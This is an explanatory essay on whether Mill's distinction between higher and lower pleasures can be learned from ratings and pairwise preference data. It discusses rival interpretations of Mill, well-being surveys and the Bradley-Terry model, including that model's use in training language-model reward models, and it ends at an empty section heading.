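# Whether Qualitative Rankings of Satisfactions Can Be Learned from Human Preference Data

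## What a ranking of higher and lower satisfactions claims

A qualitative ranking of satisfactions orders enjoyments by kind, so that a difference in amount does not by itself settle which is better. Someone who ranks poetry above dessert in this sense means more than that poetry pleases them longer or more strongly. Most modern discussion of the idea starts from the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), where the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that some pleasures are higher than others, and that the preferences of people who know both kinds show which are higher.

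Mill thereby made a question about value look answerable by asking people. If he was right, anyone with enough of the right preference data (the recorded ratings, choices and comparisons from which researchers infer what someone prefers) should be able to work out the ranking. Whether they can depends first on what the ranking claims, which Mill's readers have never agreed on.

### Poetry, push-pin and Mill's test

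Mill was defending utilitarianism, the doctrine that actions are right in proportion to their tendency to promote happiness. He defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and held that nothing else is desirable as an end. That last claim is hedonism, which its opponents called a doctrine worthy only of swine. The charge had some force against Mill's predecessor Jeremy Bentham, who valued a pleasure by its intensity and duration and gave no weight to its source. *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (Gibbs, 1986) quotes a line that Mill attributed to Bentham: "Quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry". Push-pin was a simple children's game.

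A follower of Bentham can still recommend poetry because a reader needs no companion to enjoy it and is less likely to tire of it, as Saunders points out in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* (2010). Mill accepted arguments of this sort as far as they went, but they depend on circumstances. Saunders gives the example of a man on the night before his execution, when it no longer matters that he would be less likely to tire of poetry. If poetry and another pastime would give him the same amount of pleasure, Bentham has no reason to recommend poetry, but Mill wanted to say that poetry is still better.

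Mill's test has two conditions. Under the first, which might be called the preference condition, one pleasure is more desirable than another if "all or almost all who have experience of both give a decided preference" to it, and do so for reasons other than a feeling of moral obligation. The second, a refusal condition, is met if the judges place one pleasure so far above the other that they prefer it even knowing that more discontent comes with it, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other "which their nature is capable of". Mill concludes that a pleasure meeting this condition is so superior in quality that quantity is "of small account".

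Each clause narrows what counts as evidence. A competent judge needs more than exposure to both pleasures. Mill wants people equally acquainted with the two and equally able to appreciate and enjoy them, and he adds that they should have habits of self-observation. Someone whose taste for poetry has died no longer qualifies. Mill compares the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant, and believes that people who sink into lower pleasures have usually lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones first. Where the judges differ, the majority's verdict is final. (Whether people who lack an experience could know its rank in some other way is a separate dispute.)

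Mill also requires the preference to be "decided." People often choose the nearer, lesser good from weakness of character, and Mill does not count this as preferring it. Saunders therefore warns against confusing the test with what economists call revealed preference, which equates what a person prefers with what the person picks. Most people who know both poetry and push-pin will pick poetry on some evenings and push-pin on others, so if every pick showed which pleasure was higher, each would be higher than the other.

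The appeal to an experienced judge is much older than Mill. In Book IX of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates compare the lives of a lover of gain, a lover of honour and a lover of wisdom (the philosopher). Everyone who succeeds at anything tastes honour, and the philosopher has also known the pleasures of gain, but only the philosopher knows the delight of understanding what is real. Since judging well requires experience, wisdom and reason, Plato concludes that the pleasures the philosopher approves are the truest and that the philosopher's life is the pleasantest. Gibbs traces the parallel with Mill almost clause by clause, though he doubts that Mill noticed it. He also finds that Mill, unlike Plato, admits that the wise may be less satisfied with their lot than fools are with theirs.

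Interpreters disagree about whether the preference condition is enough. Dale Miller and others think it is, provided the judge compares equal amounts of the two pleasures. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, argues that Mill requires both conditions. Mill promises "but one possible answer" to the question of what quality is, so he can hardly be giving two. Mill also faulted Bentham elsewhere for refusing to say a little more than the truth in one sentence and correct it in the next, and Beaumont thinks Mill does this in the two sentences that state the conditions. This evidence is suggestive but falls short of proof. A researcher can test the preference condition by offering judges equal amounts of two pleasures, but testing the refusal condition requires raising the amount of one pleasure repeatedly to see whether the judges ever give way.

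### Four readings of "higher"

Two terms make the disagreement easier to state. An exchange rate is the amount of one satisfaction that just makes up for the loss of one unit of another. Lexical priority is the relation in which any amount of one good, however small, outranks any amount of another, however large. With poetry and push-pin:

- *Exchange rate of ten:* Anna gives up an hour of poetry for eleven hours of push-pin, but not for nine.
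- *Lexical priority:* Tom refuses eleven hours, eleven thousand hours, and every larger number.

The word "lexical" comes from the way dictionaries order words. As Millgram explains in *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes* (2008), the second letters of two words affect their alphabetical order only if the first letters are the same. Similarly, push-pin affects how Tom ranks two evenings only if both contain the same amount of poetry.

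In *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part II*, Jonathan Riley (2009) holds that one pleasure is higher than another if and only if even a bit of it is more pleasant than any finite quantity of the other. On his reading, Mill's competent judges would therefore never trade a higher pleasure for any finite amount of a lower one. Riley calls this an infinite superiority, though he does not mean that anyone can experience an infinite amount of pleasure. The result is a hierarchy with several levels. The sense of security that comes from equal rights ranks above ordinary pleasures, and some aesthetic and spiritual pleasures may rank higher still.

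Riley's reading has some textual support, but not much. In an 1854 diary entry, which Beaumont quotes, Mill wrote that "less of a higher kind is preferable to more of a lower", with no limit on how much more. But Mill's published test covers only quantities that the judges' nature is capable of. Schmidt-Petri, in *On an Interpretation of Mill's Qualitative Utilitarianism*, contends that Riley's supporting quotations lose their force when read in context. Riley (2008), in *What are Millian Qualitative Superiorities?*, replies that Schmidt-Petri has misrepresented him and ignored obvious support in the text.

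Beaumont argues that Mill's published passage, by itself, supports only the claim that the smallest quantity of the higher pleasure is worth more than any quantity of the lower that a person could experience in one life. He leaves open whether Mill's other writings support the stronger claim of full lexical priority.

Beaumont's second proposal is that Mill was ranking the enjoyment of whole "modes of existence" over a day, a week or longer. Mill's main examples compare such modes: a human being and a pig, an instructed person and an ignoramus. On this reading, Socrates eating dessert is still enjoying a human life, and within that life the difference between reading and dessert may be only one of quantity. If so, a researcher would have to compare a life that includes the ability to enjoy poetry with a life that does not, rather than an hour of poetry with an hour of push-pin.

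This proposal is appealing partly because it avoids a standard objection, which Beaumont adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Most people would prefer a life with slightly fewer books and a great deal of dessert to a life full of books with no dessert. If books had strict lexical priority, that choice would be a mistake, but under Beaumont's proposal it just adds variety to a single mode of existence.

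Saunders takes the objection to show that lexical priority was never the general rule. Quality and quantity are separate properties of a pleasure, and a person choosing between pleasures weighs one against the other. A drinker may well choose a glass of superb wine over a bottle of poor wine, yet prefer that bottle to a thimbleful of wine only slightly better. "Higher" is then a comparative term like "taller". Chess is higher than draughts and draughts higher than push-pin, but no line divides higher pleasures from lower ones. Saunders reads the refusal condition as a hypothetical: *if* judges would refuse any amount of the other pleasure they are capable of, then the gap in quality is enormous. Some pairs may be like that, as in Roger Crisp's imagined choice between the composer Haydn's life and an oyster's life of any length, but most need not be. His best textual evidence, given in the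 later *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, is that Mill describes the judges' preference as both the test of quality and "the rule for measuring it against quantity", a rule that would be unnecessary if quality always won.

On another reading, people freely trade individual pleasures but will not trade away their capacity for higher ones. In *Rethinking 'Higher' and 'Lower' Pleasures*, Davies describes someone choosing between an evening out with friends and a night in with a takeaway and television. If competent judges always went out, hardly anyone would count as competent. Davies thinks people would refuse to lose their capacity for mental pleasure altogether, however much bodily pleasure they got in return.

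Two offers show how the readings differ in practice. In the *swap*, a judge gives up one hour of poetry, keeps plenty of other poetry, and receives some larger amount of push-pin. In the *surrender*, the judge permanently loses the capacity to enjoy poetry and everything like it, and receives any amount of push-pin pleasure, however large.

| Reading | The swap | The surrender |
| --- | --- | --- |
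| Lexical priority (Riley) | Refuses every finite amount | Refuses every finite amount |
| Whole modes of existence (Beaumont) | May accept | Refuses any amount that one life could hold |
| Trade-off (Saunders) | Accepts a large enough amount, unless the gap in quality is extreme | Depends on how wide the gap in quality is |
| Capacity (Davies) | May accept | Refuses every amount |

If competent judges accept the swap, then either Riley's reading is wrong or poetry is not a higher pleasure than push-pin. A refusal is much less informative, because Riley, Beaumont and Davies would all expect it and Saunders can allow for it. Beaumont's and Davies's readings hardly differ over the choices a real person could face, and diverge clearly only over amounts of pleasure too large for one lifetime.

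A further remark by Davies poses a problem for using the refusal condition as a test. He would not give up his capacity for *bodily* pleasure either, for any amount of mental pleasure, and he finds the life of a clever robot with no bodily enjoyments unattractive. If most people are like him, they would refuse to give up either capacity. Their refusals would show that they want to keep both, without showing that either ranks above the other.

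Anyone trying to recover a ranking from data has to allow for all four patterns, whichever Mill had in mind. "Poetry ranks above push-pin" might mean that no amount of push-pin compensates for any loss of poetry, that it takes a large but finite amount of push-pin to compensate for a small loss of poetry, or that whole lives can be ranked but the two pleasures have no fixed order within a life.

### Whether the judges discover the ranking or make it

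If the competent judges prefer poetry, they may prefer it because it is better, in which case their preference is evidence of a fact that would hold without them. Alternatively, their preference may be what makes poetry higher, with no further fact for them to be right about.

Mill's wording allows both the constitutive and the evidential reading. He sets out to explain "what makes one pleasure more valuable than another", and his answer is the judges' preference, which suggests that their preference constitutes the greater value. Saunders names Elijah Millgram as an interpreter who reads Mill this way. In his 2008 paper, Millgram writes that for Mill, whether a choice promotes utility depends on the preferences of experienced judges. Saunders himself prefers the evidential reading, arguing that we ordinarily suppose a good judge prefers something because she recognises that it is better.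 He compares Mill's judges to a jury, which tries to find out whether the defendant did it and sometimes gets it wrong. When Mill says that there can be no appeal from the judges' verdict, Saunders takes him to mean that it is final in the way the highest court's decision is, though it may still be mistaken.

If the judges' preferences constitute the ranking, learning it is a large but fairly ordinary piece of social research. A researcher who had a complete record of what every competent judge decidedly preferred would know the whole ranking. The researcher could be wrong about the ranking only by being wrong about who counts as a judge or what the judges prefer. The ranking would also change with the judges' preferences, so push-pin would be the higher pleasure if the competent judges of some later century all preferred it.

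If the preferences are only evidence, the same complete record could be wrong. The researcher also needs some reason to trust the judges, and it is not obvious where that reason would come from. Saunders thinks a pleasure is higher because it exercises higher faculties. He connects this with John Rawls's "Aristotelian Principle", the generalisation that people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as the activity grows more complex. That would give the researcher something to check the judges against. But Millgram complains that Rawls introduces the principle as a platitude and never argues for it, and Gibbs finds that Mill, unlike Plato, gives no clear account of what makes one faculty higher than another. So far, then, someone who takes the evidential reading has a plausible idea of what the judges might be detecting but no independent way to confirm that they detect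 it.

### Pleasure felt and preference fulfilled

"Satisfaction" can mean felt pleasure, such as the enjoyment a reader has while reading, or the fulfilment of a preference, which happens whenever the world turns out as a person wanted. Either can occur without the other. A poet who wants her poems to outlive her gets what she wanted if people read them after her death, though she feels nothing. A man whose children drag him into a game of push-pin may enjoy it a great deal without having wanted to play.

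Mill ranks pleasures, and he uses preferences only to test which pleasures are higher. Preference data, however, record what people prefer for any reason. To derive a ranking of pleasures from the data, a researcher has to assume that the judges chose by how enjoyable each thing is. Mill tries to ensure that they do by setting aside moral obligation and asking about the pleasures apart from their consequences.

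Mill's own explanation of why people refuse the lower life makes it doubtful that he succeeds. After considering pride and the love of liberty, he settles on "a sense of dignity". Someone who would not become a contented pig because it would be degrading may be expressing a view about what she is willing to be, not about which life feels better. Mill answers that dignity is an essential part of the happiness of those who feel it strongly, and that anyone who thinks they sacrifice happiness by refusing the lower life has confused happiness with contentment. A fool can be content because all his desires are met. Happiness in Mill's sense, as Gibbs puts it, comes from exercising and developing the specifically human faculties, and a person can have a good deal of it while many of her desires go unmet.

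This answer depends on a broad sense of "pleasure". Saunders observes that Mill seems prepared to call whatever people value as an end a part of their happiness, and any part of happiness a pleasure. In this sense, a considered preference for something as an end does show that it is a pleasure, but the ranking then tells us much less about how anything feels. Saunders also thinks that Mill often used "pleasure" for an activity, as when someone says that punting is one of their pleasures, whereas Bentham used it for a state of mind that the activity produces. A person may rank the activity of writing a poem very high and the accompanying state of mind rather low. If a questionnaire asks about "the pleasure of poetry", the responses will not show which of the two the respondent had in mind.

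### Three grades of learning

People who say a ranking can be "learned" from preference data may mean any of three things, each more demanding than the last.

The least demanding is *predicting choices*. A model does this if it uses a person's past choices to forecast which of two new options the person will take. It can forecast well without containing any ranking of kinds of satisfaction. If a woman reads poetry when she is alone and plays push-pin when friends visit, a rule based only on whether friends are visiting will predict which she does almost perfectly.

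*Identifying the ranking* means finding the ordering behind the choices, which requires that the data, however plentiful, fit only one of the rankings under consideration. A judge who turns down ten hours of push-pin for one hour of poetry might, like Tom, turn down any number, or she might value an hour of poetry at twenty hours of push-pin. Amounts of pleasure are also hard to observe. Saunders contrasts them with amounts of wine, which an onlooker can see. If someone who always wants more wine takes 125 ml of one bottle over 250 ml of another, she must think the first wine better. With pleasure, the onlooker sees only how long it lasts. A preference for one hour of poetry over two of push-pin might mean that poetry is higher in kind, or just that it is more intense, which Bentham could have accepted without changing his theory. Saunders raises the possibility, without asserting it, that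 each person is an infallible judge of how intense their own pleasures are. If that were true, self-reports could separate the two explanations.

An identified ranking may also not hold outside the society whose judges it came from. In his *System of Logic*, Mill distinguished laws of causation from merely empirical laws, which are regularities observed but not yet explained, and he warned against trusting an empirical law outside the conditions in which it was observed. Millgram applies this to the higher pleasures. If the judges' preference for poetry is only an observed regularity, it holds for judges brought up in roughly the same society. Mill needed it to hold in the improved society he hoped for, so Millgram argues that he needed to explain psychologically why the preference arises.

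*Showing that the ranking is correct* is the most demanding task. It requires giving someone who doubts that poetry is better than push-pin a reason to change their mind. If the judges' preferences constitute the ranking, identification is enough, at least for a doubter who accepts that account of what "higher" means. If the preferences are evidence for the ranking, the task also requires an argument that the judges are reliable.

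Mill may not have been trying to prove that some pleasures are better than others. His critics complain that he produced little evidence about what actual judges prefer, and Saunders replies that he did not need to. The opponents who called hedonism a philosophy for swine already believed that poetry was better than push-pin, and Mill wanted to show that a hedonist could agree with them. On this reading, Mill's chapter assumes that poetry is better and does not argue for it. A follower of Bentham, who does not share that assumption, would have to be convinced by the judges' preferences themselves.

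## Rating satisfactions one at a time

The simplest way to learn how people rank satisfactions is to have them score each one separately and then sort the scores. If someone gives an hour of poetry 8 out of 10 and an hour of push-pin 7, poetry ranks higher. Ratings are easy to collect because the person never has to choose between the two or give anything up. But a researcher who wants to know more than the order, such as how much push-pin would make up for a lost hour of poetry, has to make many assumptions that go beyond what the person said.

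### How researchers collect ratings

The methods differ mainly in when people answer. The National Academies' *Subjective Well-Being* (2013) describes experience sampling, in which researchers prompt people several times a day to report how they feel right then. For retrospective scores, people rate a whole day, or their life in general, from memory. Day reconstruction falls between the two. In *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues asked 909 employed women to break the previous day into episodes and report what they did and how they felt in each. The answers closely matched established findings from experience sampling, and researchers didn't have to interrupt the women during the day.

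Memory matters because Mill's judges have to compare satisfactions. Someone playing push-pin can report how pleasant it is, but to compare it with poetry she has to remember poetry. When people evaluate a past episode as a whole, however, they tend to judge it by its best or worst moment and its ending, and to neglect how long it lasted. A researcher can therefore infer little about the total pleasure in an evening from a score of 7 for "last night's push-pin."

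### What an 8 means

A score out of 10 depends on what the respondent puts at each end of the scale. Scores for poetry and push-pin are comparable if 10 means "the best hour of anything", but not if respondents rating push-pin take it to mean "the best hour of push-pin". In that case, an 8 only means it was a good game. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a large survey, labelled the ends of a 0–100 slider "Lowest level possible" and "Highest level possible". This wording fits any aspect of life and sounds extreme enough to stop answers from bunching at the ends, but it doesn't ensure that the highest possible level of one thing is as good as the highest possible level of another.

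The same economists use fruit to illustrate the difficulty. Whether people value watermelons more than grapes may depend on whether one counts pieces or pounds. Market goods have prices, so one can compare a dollar's worth of each, but enjoyment has no such unit.

Doing arithmetic with the scores also requires the steps between them to be equal. A respondent may need a far better poem to go from 7 to 8 than from 3 to 4. And one person's 8 may be another person's 6, even if they enjoyed the poem equally. In a companion survey, Benjamin and colleagues partly correct for this by asking questions whose true answer they assume is the same for everyone, such as whether people would play down how much they want something because wanting it looks bad. Any systematic difference in the answers then reflects how people use the scale. This correction doesn't work for the enjoyment of poetry, because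 people differ in taste as well as in how they use the scale.

### Adding up the hours

Suppose these problems are solved, and a single judge rates poetry at 8 an hour and push-pin at 7. A researcher who multiplies ratings by hours gets 8 for one hour of poetry and 14 for two hours of push-pin, and even 69 minutes of push-pin would score higher than the hour of poetry.

The judge's answers don't imply this. She rated one hour of poetry and one hour of push-pin, but never said that a second hour of push-pin counts as much as the first, or that any number of hours could make up for the poetry. Adding the scores rules out lexical priority whatever the data, because enough repetitions of any positive score will exceed any larger one. If she had rated poetry 10 and push-pin 1, a little over ten hours of push-pin would still outscore the hour of poetry.

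The researcher could also have averaged the scores over time, as one might to describe how pleasant an evening was. An evening of push-pin then scores 7 however long it lasts, and never catches up with poetry. This looks like lexical priority, but it too comes from the arithmetic. (Averaging also has the odd consequence that an hour of push-pin after an hour of poetry makes the evening worse, since the average falls to 7.5.)

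Even someone willing to add up ratings over time needs to know which rating counts as zero. If an hour that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant would get a 5, then poetry is 3 points above neutral and push-pin is 2, and the break-even point moves from 69 minutes of push-pin to 90. If neutral is 6, it moves to two hours. So the ratings determine which pleasure ranks higher for equal times, but how much push-pin matches an hour of poetry depends on assumptions about the scale.

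### Pleasure and worth as separate scores

A natural response is that one score is too few. Suppose the judge rates pleasantness and worth separately, and gives poetry 5 for pleasantness and 9 for worth, and push-pin 8 and 3. These scores record that she finds push-pin more fun and poetry more worthwhile, which the single rating missed.

These ratings still don't show which activity she ranks higher, because people who give identical ratings could weigh pleasantness and worth differently. If the two scores count equally, poetry wins by 14 to 11. If pleasantness counts double, the activities tie at 19, and if it counts triple, push-pin wins by 27 to 24. Poetry wins if worth has lexical priority, and push-pin wins if pleasantness does.

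Adding up hours is a problem here too. If push-pin has 3 points of worth an hour, four hours of it have more worth than an hour of poetry. To keep poetry ranked above any amount of push-pin, the researcher has to assume either that push-pin has no worth or that worth doesn't accumulate with time.

Mathew White and Paul Dolan collected such ratings for ordinary activities in *Accounting for the richness of daily activities* (2009). They had 625 members of a German online panel reconstruct the previous day. For each episode, participants rated six feelings from 0 to 6, including how happy, relaxed or anxious they were. The *pleasure* score was the average of the positive feelings minus the average of the negative ones. Participants also reported how focused, engaged and competent they felt, and whether the episode was meaningful, useful to others or helpful for achieving important goals. The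 average of these six answers was the *reward* score. The analysis covered 3,057 single-activity episodes across 18 kinds of activity.

Activities ranked differently on pleasure and reward. Work and housework were less pleasurable than average but relatively rewarding, while watching television and eating were more pleasurable than average but less rewarding. Jarrett (2009), in *Maybe having kids is a good idea after all*, points out that time with children came near the middle for pleasure, along with sex, but close to the top for reward. Reading, the activity on the list closest to poetry, was more pleasurable than time with children and did not differ reliably from it in reward. Television was also more pleasurable than time with children, but less rewarding. The kind of activity explained 23% of the variation in reward and only 7% of the variation in pleasure. If satisfactions do differ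 in kind, it is more promising to look for differences in worth than for differences in momentary feeling.

The reward score is at best a loose measure of Mill's quality, though, because Mill wanted judges to compare pleasures apart from their consequences, and usefulness to others and progress towards one's goals are largely consequences. This may be why work came top. White and Dolan also suspect that people may rate unpleasant activities as rewarding to justify the time they spent on them. Differences between people accounted for 45% of the variation in pleasure and 42% in reward, which could be due to personality or to how people use the scale, and the study cannot separate the two.

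White and Dolan also asked how satisfied people were with each episode, all things considered, so the pleasure and reward scores can be weighed against each other. Pleasure alone explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction, and reward explained another 7%. When both were included, a typical difference in pleasure went with about twice as much change in satisfaction as a typical difference in reward. This doesn't establish an exchange rate of two to one, because a linear regression would give a finite rate whatever people's priorities were, and "satisfaction" is just another rating. Weighting by time also changes the results. Shopping and housework were less rewarding than time with children, but this difference disappeared once White and Dolan multiplied each score by the logarithm of the episode's length, because people spent longer on shopping and housework.

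### Using choices to weight the scores

Another way to weigh the aspects of a good life is to ask people what they would give up. In Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues' *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, people usually said they would choose the option they expected to give them greater well-being. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped to explain the systematic exceptions.

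Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, used such choices to estimate weights for 136 aspects of well-being, which they compiled from philosophy, psychology and economics. Each weight estimates an aspect's *marginal utility*, the value of having a little more of it. The 4,608 Americans whose answers were analysed chose between options that differed on two to six aspects. One option might rate "much higher" on health, for example, and the other "slightly higher" on freedom. Among 108 aspects of personal life, being a good person who lives by their values came fourth and having a meaningful life came tenth, while "how happy you feel" came 39th. This ranking may favour Mill's view, although it does not show that people would refuse to trade meaning for happiness.

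The 2025 survey made the trade-offs more exact. Respondents first rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100 and then chose between changes of 1 to 8 points from those levels. For example, someone might choose between raising one aspect from 58 to 62 and raising another from 70 to 75. The main sample of 896 people made 574,282 such choices about 126 aspects.

Applied to poetry and push-pin, the model assumes that a person picks the improvement in poetry when

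*M*(poetry) × Δ(poetry) > *M*(push-pin) × Δ(push-pin),

where *M* is the marginal utility of one point and Δ is the number of points on offer. The model also allows for random error. The person's exchange rate is *M*(poetry) divided by *M*(push-pin).

Benjamin and colleagues found the largest weights for family well-being, financial security and health. The top item was "Your children's health", for which they counted only parents' answers. One point on that item was worth about 67 points on an average aspect, while one point of life satisfaction was worth about two. The order hardly changed when they measured each aspect in standard deviations instead of points, so the unit problem does not seem to have produced the overall pattern.

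These weights imply exchange rates, but only because the model requires them. If each aspect has a finite *M*, enough points of one will always make up for a small loss of another. The 2012 survey makes a similar assumption, that utility changes smoothly as the aspects change, so neither survey can identify lexical priority as such.

The figure of 67 shows how much depends on the model. No respondent ever saw an offer of 67 points for one. The changes ran from 1 to 8 points, so the most lopsided offer was eight to one. A parent whose exchange rate is 67 would turn down every such offer, and so would a parent who puts children's health above any amount of anything else. To get a number like 67, the model has to rely on how often people choose the other option, which it treats partly as error, and on comparisons with aspects of intermediate value. A parent with a strict priority could easily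 end up in the results as someone with a very large exchange rate. (Direct tests for lexical priority have to raise the offers much further.)

Wanting more of something is also different from ranking it higher in kind. For many aspects, people who already had a lot placed less value on a little more. Someone with shelves of poetry and no one to play with might give up a lot for a game of push-pin and still think poetry the higher satisfaction. The weights are therefore useful for their purpose, which is deciding what would improve people's lives from where they are now, but they reflect both how highly people rank an aspect and how little of it they have. Besides, most of the 126 aspects are not satisfactions in Mill's sense. People care about their children's good health, for example, for the children's sake as well as for the pleasure it brings.

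People may also answer in ways that make them look good, which may be partly why status and income relative to others ranked near the bottom. In the survey as first circulated, about 15% of the variation in the weights was explained by a measure of how embarrassing it would be to want each aspect. Benjamin and colleagues have since reported a range of estimates, from ones that take the answers at face value to ones that probably overcorrect for this bias, and family, money and health still rank highest.

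The survey also found some evidence against equal steps. When respondents directly rated how important each aspect was, their average ratings rose in a roughly straight line with the *logarithm* of the weights from the trade-offs. Each extra step on the importance scale therefore multiplied the weight by about the same factor, instead of adding the same amount. The authors caution that a "point" may not mean the same thing for different aspects or at different levels. But if ratings of poetry and push-pin worked like this, and each step doubled the value, an 8 would be worth two 7s. Two hours of push-pin rated 7 would then only tie with an hour of poetry rated 8, whereas simple addition puts push-pin ahead by 14 to 8.

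### Whether the brain has one kind of pleasantness

All ratings of pleasantness put poetry and push-pin on the same scale. A defender of higher satisfactions might object that higher and lower pleasantness are two different sensations, which cannot be traded against each other. The philosopher Roger Crisp and the neuroscientist Morten Kringelbach argue that current brain research counts against this view.

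They reason that two such different sensations should come from noticeably different brain states. On what they call the bolt-on view, music, drinks and sport all become pleasant in the same way, when a shared pleasure circuit becomes active alongside the rest of the experience. On the dissimilarity view, different kinds of pleasure have different circuits. Imaging studies have found strikingly similar activity for food, sex, drugs, friends, music and art, in a network that some neuroscientists call a "common currency". Crisp and Kringelbach add that evolution tends to reuse existing circuits rather than build new ones, and that a common currency would help people decide when they can safely listen to music instead of looking after their children. They conclude that evidence for two kinds of pleasantness is lacking, but allow that better imaging might find some.

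Crisp and Kringelbach also consider a good reply. The pleasure circuit may be the same in both cases, but thinking transforms the whole experience, so that enjoying a poem is more than understanding it plus some pleasantness. They answer that the pleasantness of lemonade feels much the same to them as that of music. They also think that a further difference in feeling would need further machinery in the brain, and see no reason for such machinery to have evolved. Neither answer is very strong. They admit that people are not particularly good at introspection, and that much of the argument will have to rely on it until scientists know more about how thought and pleasure combine in the brain.

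If they are right, the result matters most to a strict hedonist. If only pleasantness has value, and it is a single sensation, poetry can be better than push-pin only by being more pleasant. This still allows a ranking, but it makes lexical priority hard to explain.

Shared brain circuits are a much weaker objection to ranking activities by their worth. Kringelbach and his fellow neuroscientist Kent Berridge draw a sharp conceptual distinction between pleasure and engagement and meaning, though they find that the two go together in happy people. A common currency in the brain also doesn't imply that people will accept every trade. Someone who wouldn't give up an hour of poetry for any amount of push-pin may register the pleasantness of both in the same circuit, and refuse because of something else about poetry. And if scientists had found two entirely separate circuits, they would have shown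 that the pleasures differ, but not which is higher.

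## Fitting a single score to comparisons

A researcher can ask people whether they prefer poetry or push-pin instead of asking them to rate each separately. People then don't have to decide what a rating of 8 means, and their answers tend to be more consistent. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgements both ways. One annotator's ratings averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of ratings at the ends of the scale ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. Annotators who compared items in pairs produced rankings that agreed more closely.

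Mill's test is also a comparison, so preference data seems suitable. The choices still have to be converted into a ranking, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each option one score, and the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their scores.

### From choices to scores

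The data are a list of pairs, with the chosen option marked in each. If *r*A and *r*B are the scores of options A and B, then

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))).

When A and B have equal scores, the probability that people choose A is 50%. As A's score rises further above B's, that probability approaches 100% but never reaches it. A's score minus B's is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose A over B.

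Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which uses the model to rank research proposals, describes a simple procedure. Each option has a positive "strength", whose logarithm is its score, and all the strengths start out equal. To update an option's strength, the computer divides the number of comparisons with each opponent by the sum of the two options' current strengths, adds up the results, and divides the option's number of wins by that total. It then rescales all the strengths to add up to 1, and repeats the process until they stop changing.

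Suppose people choose between an hour of poetry and an hour of push-pin 100 times and pick poetry 90 times. Both strengths start at 0.5. Poetry's new strength is 90 ÷ (100 ÷ 1) = 0.9, push-pin's is 0.1, and further rounds don't change them. Poetry's strength is nine times push-pin's, so the score gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

With more options, the model gives each one a score, which produces a complete ranking and a predicted probability for every pair, including pairs that nobody compared. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2.2 and 0 lead to the same predictions as scores of 102.2 and 100. Researchers therefore fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making the scores add up to zero, as in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026). Because the zero point is arbitrary, multiplying a score by a number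 of hours makes no sense. To estimate an exchange rate, a researcher would have to enter different amounts as separate options, such as five, ten and twenty hours of push-pin, and look for the amount at which choices against an hour of poetry split evenly.

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) mentions the model's use for sports teams and consumer products, and notes that Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are a version of it that updates with players' results game by game. The model also plays a large part in training language models. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the chatbot to give responses that score highly. The reward model is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes.

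In *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert illustrates the task by asking which of two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. He calls preferences an imperfect way to formulate the problem, partly because a reward model has to compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste into one number. A score for poetry would similarly have to combine how pleasant a poem is with how worthwhile it is.

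### What the size of a gap measures

The gap grows slowly as choices become more one-sided, until they become unanimous.

| Share choosing poetry | Odds | Best-fitting score gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |
| 100% | no choices for push-pin | infinite |

If everyone chooses poetry, a larger gap always makes the data more probable, so no finite gap fits best. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that this is a problem in language-model training, where developers commonly treat each recorded choice as certain even if the annotator only just preferred the winner. One remedy is to penalise large gaps, and *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a method of this kind. But then the size of the gap depends partly on the penalty. Suppose a researcher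 keeps the gap finite by crediting each side with half an extra win. Ten choices out of ten for poetry then give a gap of ln 21, about 3.0, and a thousand out of a thousand give about 7.6, although the judges may feel the same about poetry in both cases.

The gap between two options' fitted scores measures how consistently people choose one over the other, so an infinite gap need not indicate lexical priority. If everyone chooses an hour of poetry over 59 minutes of the same poetry, the best-fitting gap is infinite, although the options differ by only one minute and not in kind. If 70% choose poetry over push-pin, the gap is only 0.85, even if those people care about poetry enormously. A slight preference that everyone shares therefore produces a larger gap than a strong preference that some people don't share. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives the example that nearly everyone will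 prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. If the choice frequencies are the same, the model treats the two improvements as equally important.

*ResponseRank* (2025) sets out the opposing view that choice frequencies do carry information about strength of preference, because people choose more consistently when the options are further apart in value. This would be right if every comparison were equally noisy. But 60 minutes of poetry is very easy to compare with 59 minutes of the same poetry, because they differ only in length, whereas poetry and push-pin differ in many ways. So a small difference in value can produce unanimity in the first comparison, while a much larger one can leave people divided in the second.

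There is some evidence that strength and consistency go together, but only loosely. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used a dataset where annotators recorded how strongly they preferred one response to another. A held-out annotator agreed with strong preferences only 3.65 percentage points more often than with weak ones. The test covered only cases where the other annotators all favoured the same response, which may have left little room for a bigger difference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* also reports that the model poorly predicts annotators' direct judgments of how much better a response is.

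The size of the gap is therefore not evidence for or against a difference in kind. The gap is also the same whether every judge picks poetry nine evenings in ten or nine judges in ten always pick it, a difference that matters a great deal when pooling different judges' answers.

### When one score per option does not fit

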